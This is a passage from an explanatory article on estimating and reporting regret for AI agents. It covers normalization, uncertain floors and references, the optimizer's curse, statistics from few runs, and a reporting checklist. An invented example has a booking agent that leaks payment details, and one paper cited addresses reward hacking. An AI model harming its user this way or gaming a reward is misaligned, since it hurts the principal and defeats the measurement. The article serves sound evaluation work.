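As in the blocks tasks, small errors matter a lot when random play is worth nearly as much as the best policy, and a single such task can distort an average. Suppose an agent has a normalized regret of 0.2 in each of 49 tasks. In a fiftieth task, the best policy is worth 10, random play 9.9 and the agent 9.4. The agent lost only 0.6 points, but its normalized regret is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which raises its mean over all 50 tasks from 0.20 to 0.32. If random play were really worth 9.95, its normalized regret in that task would be 12 and its mean 0.44.

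Setting a minimum for the denominator, as Ta and colleagues do with ε, limits this effect. With a minimum of 1, the agent would score 0.6 in the fiftieth task. But a score of 1 in that task would no longer mean that the agent did as well as the floor. The minimum is also in utility points, so changing the unit of utility could change the result.

If the range is zero, no policy can do better than the floor. Turner defines proportional regret as 0 in that case, which makes sense for a single task but can make an agent's average look better than it should. Adding eight tasks in which the agent's choices make no difference would lower A's mean normalized regret from 0.25 to 0.05. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving such tasks out and stating how many they removed.

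### What normalizing does to the stakes

Even when the ranges are large and well measured, normalizing removes information about how much each task matters. Suppose one agent always chooses the right dose of a medicine but picks the font for the label at random, and another does the reverse. With random play as the floor, both have a mean normalized regret of 0.5.

The invented example shows a milder version. With the random floor, A's lead over C in the travel task is 70% of that task's range, while C's lead in the negotiation, though larger in points, is only 15% of the range. If a point is worth the same to the principal in both tasks, she would lose 8 points by following the normalized ranking and choosing A.

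One way to keep the stakes is to add up the regrets and the ranges before dividing:

$$\frac{\sum_t \left(V_t(\text{best}) - V_t(\text{agent})\right)}{\sum_t \left(V_t(\text{best}) - V_t(\text{floor})\right)}$$

This ratio of sums is the mean of the normalized regrets, weighted by each task's range, whereas the mean of ratios weights all tasks equally.

| | Total regret | Mean of ratios, random floor | Ratio of sums, random floor | Mean of ratios, worst floor | Ratio of sums, worst floor |
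|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 41 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| Agent B | 56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.155 | 0.19 |
| Agent C | 33 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.1025 | 0.11 |

The ratio of sums always ranks agents in the same order as total regret, whichever floor we use, because the denominator is the same for every agent. But it requires scores in a common unit. If the evaluator had scored travel in hundredths of a point, the ratio of sums with the random floor would be 0.13 for A and 0.75 for C, while the mean of ratios would be unchanged.

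Raw regret is the better choice when tasks share a unit, such as dollars, and the principal wants to know how much she loses or which agent to use for all her tasks. It is also safer when one task could go catastrophically wrong, because it shows the size of the loss. Normalized regret is more useful when points in different tasks aren't comparable, or when a developer wants to find the tasks where an agent falls furthest short of what was possible.

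If there is no common unit, the evaluator can ask the principal how much she would value going from random play to the best policy in the negotiation, compared with the same improvement in the travel task. If she says ten times as much, he can give the normalized regrets weights of 10/11 and 1/11. These weights produce the ratio of sums in the table for the random floor, which is 0.30 for C and 0.37 for A. His question has to specify the floor, because her answer might be very different if the travel task started from leaked payment details.

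## Estimating the reference values and reporting the result

In the invented example so far, every value was known. A real evaluator can only estimate the agent's value, the reference and the floor, and an error in any of these estimates changes the result. Some errors average out over many runs, but others bias regret upward or downward.

### What to settle before the first run

The evaluator should first write down the principal's utility, the actions the task allows and the information each policy may use, because the reference value is undefined without them. The evaluator should then fix the test conditions. Ta and colleagues calculate every RegretBench score under one stated configuration, which specifies the set of requests, the simulated user's behaviour, the model that plays the user, the maximum number of turns, the number of repetitions, the random seed and the price of text.

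The plan should also cover runs that fail. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but leaving them out could make an agent that often gets stuck look better than it is. Suppose A finishes 20 of 25 negotiations with an average value of 60 and never finishes the other 5, which leaves the old contract in force at a value of 40. Its average over all 25 is 56, so leaving out the failures would lower its measured regret by 4 points.

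### Testing all the policies on the same instances

Some suppliers are easier to negotiate with than others, so if the agent and the human face different suppliers, part of the measured regret is due to luck. Most of that luck cancels when both face the same suppliers and we subtract one result from the other.

Suppose A and the human each negotiate with 25 suppliers, and each one's results have a standard deviation of 20 points. If they negotiate with different suppliers, the 95% confidence interval for A's regret of 10 runs from about −1 to 21, so A might be as good as the human. If they negotiate with the same suppliers and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from about 6.5 to 13.5.

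Everitt and colleagues use the same blocks for the model's return, the ceiling and random play in each round of their simulation.

Matching only the random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, is less reliable than matching the task instances. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each variant of its method with the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because graphics processors don't repeat calculations exactly.

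For normalized regret, the evaluator can get an interval with the bootstrap. He draws 25 suppliers at random from the 25 he tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the agent's value, the reference, the floor and the ratio from that draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. If he treated the reference and the floor as exact, the interval would usually be too narrow if the policies had faced different suppliers, but it could be too wide if they had faced the same ones, because the luck they share would no longer cancel.

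### Why the best of several estimates is too high

An evaluator who doesn't know the best possible policy might test several good candidates and use the highest result as the reference value. Suppose three policies each have a true value of 100, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the three estimates averages about 108.5, because choosing the highest estimate favors positive errors. An optimal agent tested separately would appear to have a regret of about 8.5 on average. With ten candidates the apparent regret would be about 15, and with a hundred about 25.

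Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. The bias is smaller when one policy is clearly the best:

| True values of the three policies | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of the policy that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 108.5 | 100 |
| 100, 90, 80 | 102.2 | 96.8 |
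| 100, 80, 60 | 100.5 | 98.4 |

The average disappointment is the difference between the last two columns, or 5.4 points in the middle row. Smith and Winkler originally gave the equivalent of 2.2, but corrected it to 5.4 in a later notice (Smith and Winkler 2007). The withdrawn figure matches the distance from the highest estimate to the best true value, which is the bias an evaluator needs to know when using that estimate as a reference. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes these two versions of the "winner's curse" and notes that someone who only wants to pick the best option needn't correct the estimates. Likewise, an inflated reference doesn't change how agents rank by raw regret if it is the same for all of them.

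One remedy is to select the policy on one set of runs and measure its value on another. Luck in the selection runs then no longer inflates the estimate, but the evaluator will sometimes select an inferior policy, so the estimate is too low on average (96.8 in the middle row), and so is regret. The true best value lies between the averages of the two estimates, so the evaluator can report both. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) studies cross-validation, which also separates selecting from measuring, and finds that its bias and variance depend heavily on the problem.

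Another remedy is to move each estimate towards the group average, and to move it further when the estimates are noisier. If the policies' true values vary about as much as the errors do, an estimate of 120 in a group that averages 100 becomes 110. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used one such method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

The same bias can make an agent look better than it is. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published score for an algorithm called CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. The published results for another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight settings that had no effect, picked the best result for each game, and reproduced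 much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

A search for an agent's worst cases has the opposite problem, because it selects tasks on which the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every one of 10,000 tasks, and the evaluator tries each task ten times. In the 100 tasks with the worst results, its measured success rate will be just under 60%. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *No Regrets* by rerunning the agent on the selected tasks and reporting only the new results.

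### When the reference is the best policy found so far

If the evaluator can't calculate the optimum, they can train a separate policy to do as well as possible in each task. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is resource-intensive when training takes many interactions. A substitute that takes fewer resources is the highest score achieved so far in the task. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) uses this score to estimate regret during training.

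This reference is too low whenever a better policy exists that nobody has found, as happened with the simulated mouse in Keys and Chests. Rutherford and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. The regret estimates were slightly higher on levels where the robot succeeded more often, although true regret should generally be lower there. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because the robot predicted its own score poorly, and the method subtracts that prediction from the highest score.

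The reference can also be too high if it comes from a single lucky score. In the coin bet, a policy that has to guess has an expected value of at most 5, but the highest score soon reaches 10 over repeated runs. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) compared each of two agents with the other's best result over several attempts. Training the agents to reduce this regret was less effective for learning complex behaviour than training them on ordinary reward. The paper suggests this may be because the regret was very noisy. The evaluator should therefore use the average result of the best policy found, rather than its best run.

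A reference of this kind also changes as people find better policies. Suppose the best known negotiating policy is worth 80 this year and 95 next year. A, which is worth 60, has a regret of 20 this year and 35 next year, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A new agent worth 70 would have a regret of 25 next year, so it would look worse than A if compared with A's old published figure of 20. To keep scores comparable, the evaluator can fix the reference and give it a version number. When he replaces it, he should recalculate the old agents' regrets, which he can do without new tests if he has kept their values.

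### How an uncertain floor changes the scores

An error in the floor doesn't affect raw regret, but it changes the denominator of normalized regret. It matters most when the range is small. The table shows what happens to C if the estimate for random play is 3 points too low or too high:

| Estimated value of random play | C in the negotiation | C in the travel task |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
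| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.14 |

C seems to do worse than random play in the last row, although neither its behaviour nor the best policy has changed. The error can also change the ranking. C has a slightly lower mean normalized regret than B with the correct floor, but a higher one if the estimated floor in the travel task is above 2.

A noisy floor tends to make regret look too large. The scores of 0.62 and 1.14 average 0.88, above the correct 0.80, because reducing the denominator by 3 changes the ratio more than increasing it by 3 does.

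Random play usually takes little compute, so the evaluator can test it far more often than they test the agent. If single runs in the travel task have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the floor is 3 after 25 runs and 1 after 225. Estimating the floor may take many more runs when disasters are rare. If one random run in 500 leaks the payment details, 225 runs will probably contain no leak.

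### Combining scores from a small number of runs

Agarwal and colleagues studied how misleading results from only a few runs can be. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and calculated human-normalized scores. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs.

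The usual summary was the median of the average scores in the 26 games. With five runs, the 95% interval for the advantage of the SPR algorithm over the DrQ algorithm ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so it was unclear which was better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reliable medians require 50 to 100 runs. Medians from small samples were also biased. For SPR, the average median from three runs differed from the 100-run figure by 0.05.

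They recommend the interquartile mean instead. The evaluator pools the normalized scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For SPR, its bias with three runs was only 0.006, and its intervals were much narrower than the median's.

They also recommend the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With the human score as the target, the gap is one minus the mean of the human-normalized scores, each capped at 1, so A does best and C worst in the invented example. If the target is the value of the best possible policy, no true value can exceed it, so the optimality gap equals mean normalized regret.

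The interquartile mean is a risky measure of misalignment because it discards the worst runs. Suppose an agent books 20 trips. Nineteen are worth 9 points each, and in the other it leaks the payment details, which is worth −90. With random play as the floor, its normalized regret is 0.1 in each ordinary trip and 10 in the leak. The interquartile mean is 0.1, which makes the agent look nearly perfect. But the ordinary mean is about 0.6, and the average trip is worth 4.05 points, less than the 5 points from doing nothing. Since regret is a difference between expected values, the evaluator needs the ordinary mean. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest averaging the worst 25% of runs to measure progress on hard tasks. Here that average is about 2.1, which clearly reflects the leak.

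For intervals, they recommend a stratified bootstrap, which redraws runs separately within each task. With 26 games, its intervals for the interquartile mean were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For the mean score in a single game, even 30 runs were often too few. However, *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for aggregate scores could be trusted only with at least 100 runs for each algorithm and task, which would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing power.

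Redrawing runs within each task shows how much the result might change if the evaluator repeated the same tasks. To predict performance on other tasks, he has to redraw the tasks too, and Agarwal and colleagues found that this made the intervals much wider. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for language models. Two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions. The invented example has only two tasks, so it supports no conclusion about a third.

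Some later papers have adopted these methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) originally used three seeds, then increased this to nine and reported interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports both. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended on average about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. A draft guide from NIST also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov.

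Small differences still require many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each version, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. These figures fit the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level:

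$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Detecting a 5-point regret in the negotiation, where σ is 20, would take about 250 negotiations per policy with different suppliers. With the same suppliers for both policies and the correlation of 0.9 assumed earlier, about 25 would be enough.

### Choosing the reference after seeing the results

Even with perfect estimates, an evaluator can flatter an agent by picking the reference afterwards. Each developer in the invented example could make a true claim to first place:

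| Agent | Reference | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | Doing nothing | The only agent that did no harm in either task |
| B | Its own capability ceiling | Left only 2 points of its ability unused |
| C | Human | The only agent that beat the human overall |

C's developer could also report only the scores normalized by the worst policy, which put C just ahead of A, and omit those normalized by random play, which put A far ahead. Choosing among several references, floors and ways of averaging gives a developer an advantage similar to that of picking the highest of several noisy estimates, except that more runs won't remove it.

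Naming the reference, the floor and the method of averaging before the tests prevents this, but a developer could still choose a weak human in advance, or plan five evaluations and publish one. A second reference, also named in advance, makes a weak human easier to spot. For example, A's regret in the negotiation is only 10 against the human but 40 against the best possible policy, so a reader who sees both figures knows that a contract could beat this human's without being excellent.

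The evaluator should also publish the unnormalized values of the agent, the reference and the floor for each task. Readers can then calculate regret against any other reference whose value they know, and check the arithmetic. The mismatched sums in RegretBench were noticed only because Ta and colleagues published rewards alongside regrets.

If an agent beats the supposed optimum by more than chance can explain, the chosen reference was wrong. The evaluator should still report the negative regret, but can add a corrected reference if they say that they chose it after seeing the results.

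### A reporting checklist

A report of regret should include:

- The principal, the utility function and its unit, and any oversight of the agent, with its cost.
- The allowed actions, the information available to each policy, and the limits on time and computing power.
- The reference and the floor, the reason for choosing them, the date of that choice, and a version number if either may change.
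- How the evaluator estimated the reference. For a human baseline, this includes who the humans were, and for a capability ceiling, how he tried to elicit the agent's full ability.
- The unnormalized values of the agent, the reference and the floor in each task.
- The number of task instances and runs, whether all policies faced the same instances, and what happened to failed runs.
- Intervals that include the uncertainty in the reference and the floor, and a statement of whether they cover only these tasks or similar ones too.
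- The mean regret, the method and weights used to combine tasks, and the results of the worst runs.
- The regret against at least one other defensible reference, and whether the conclusion changes.
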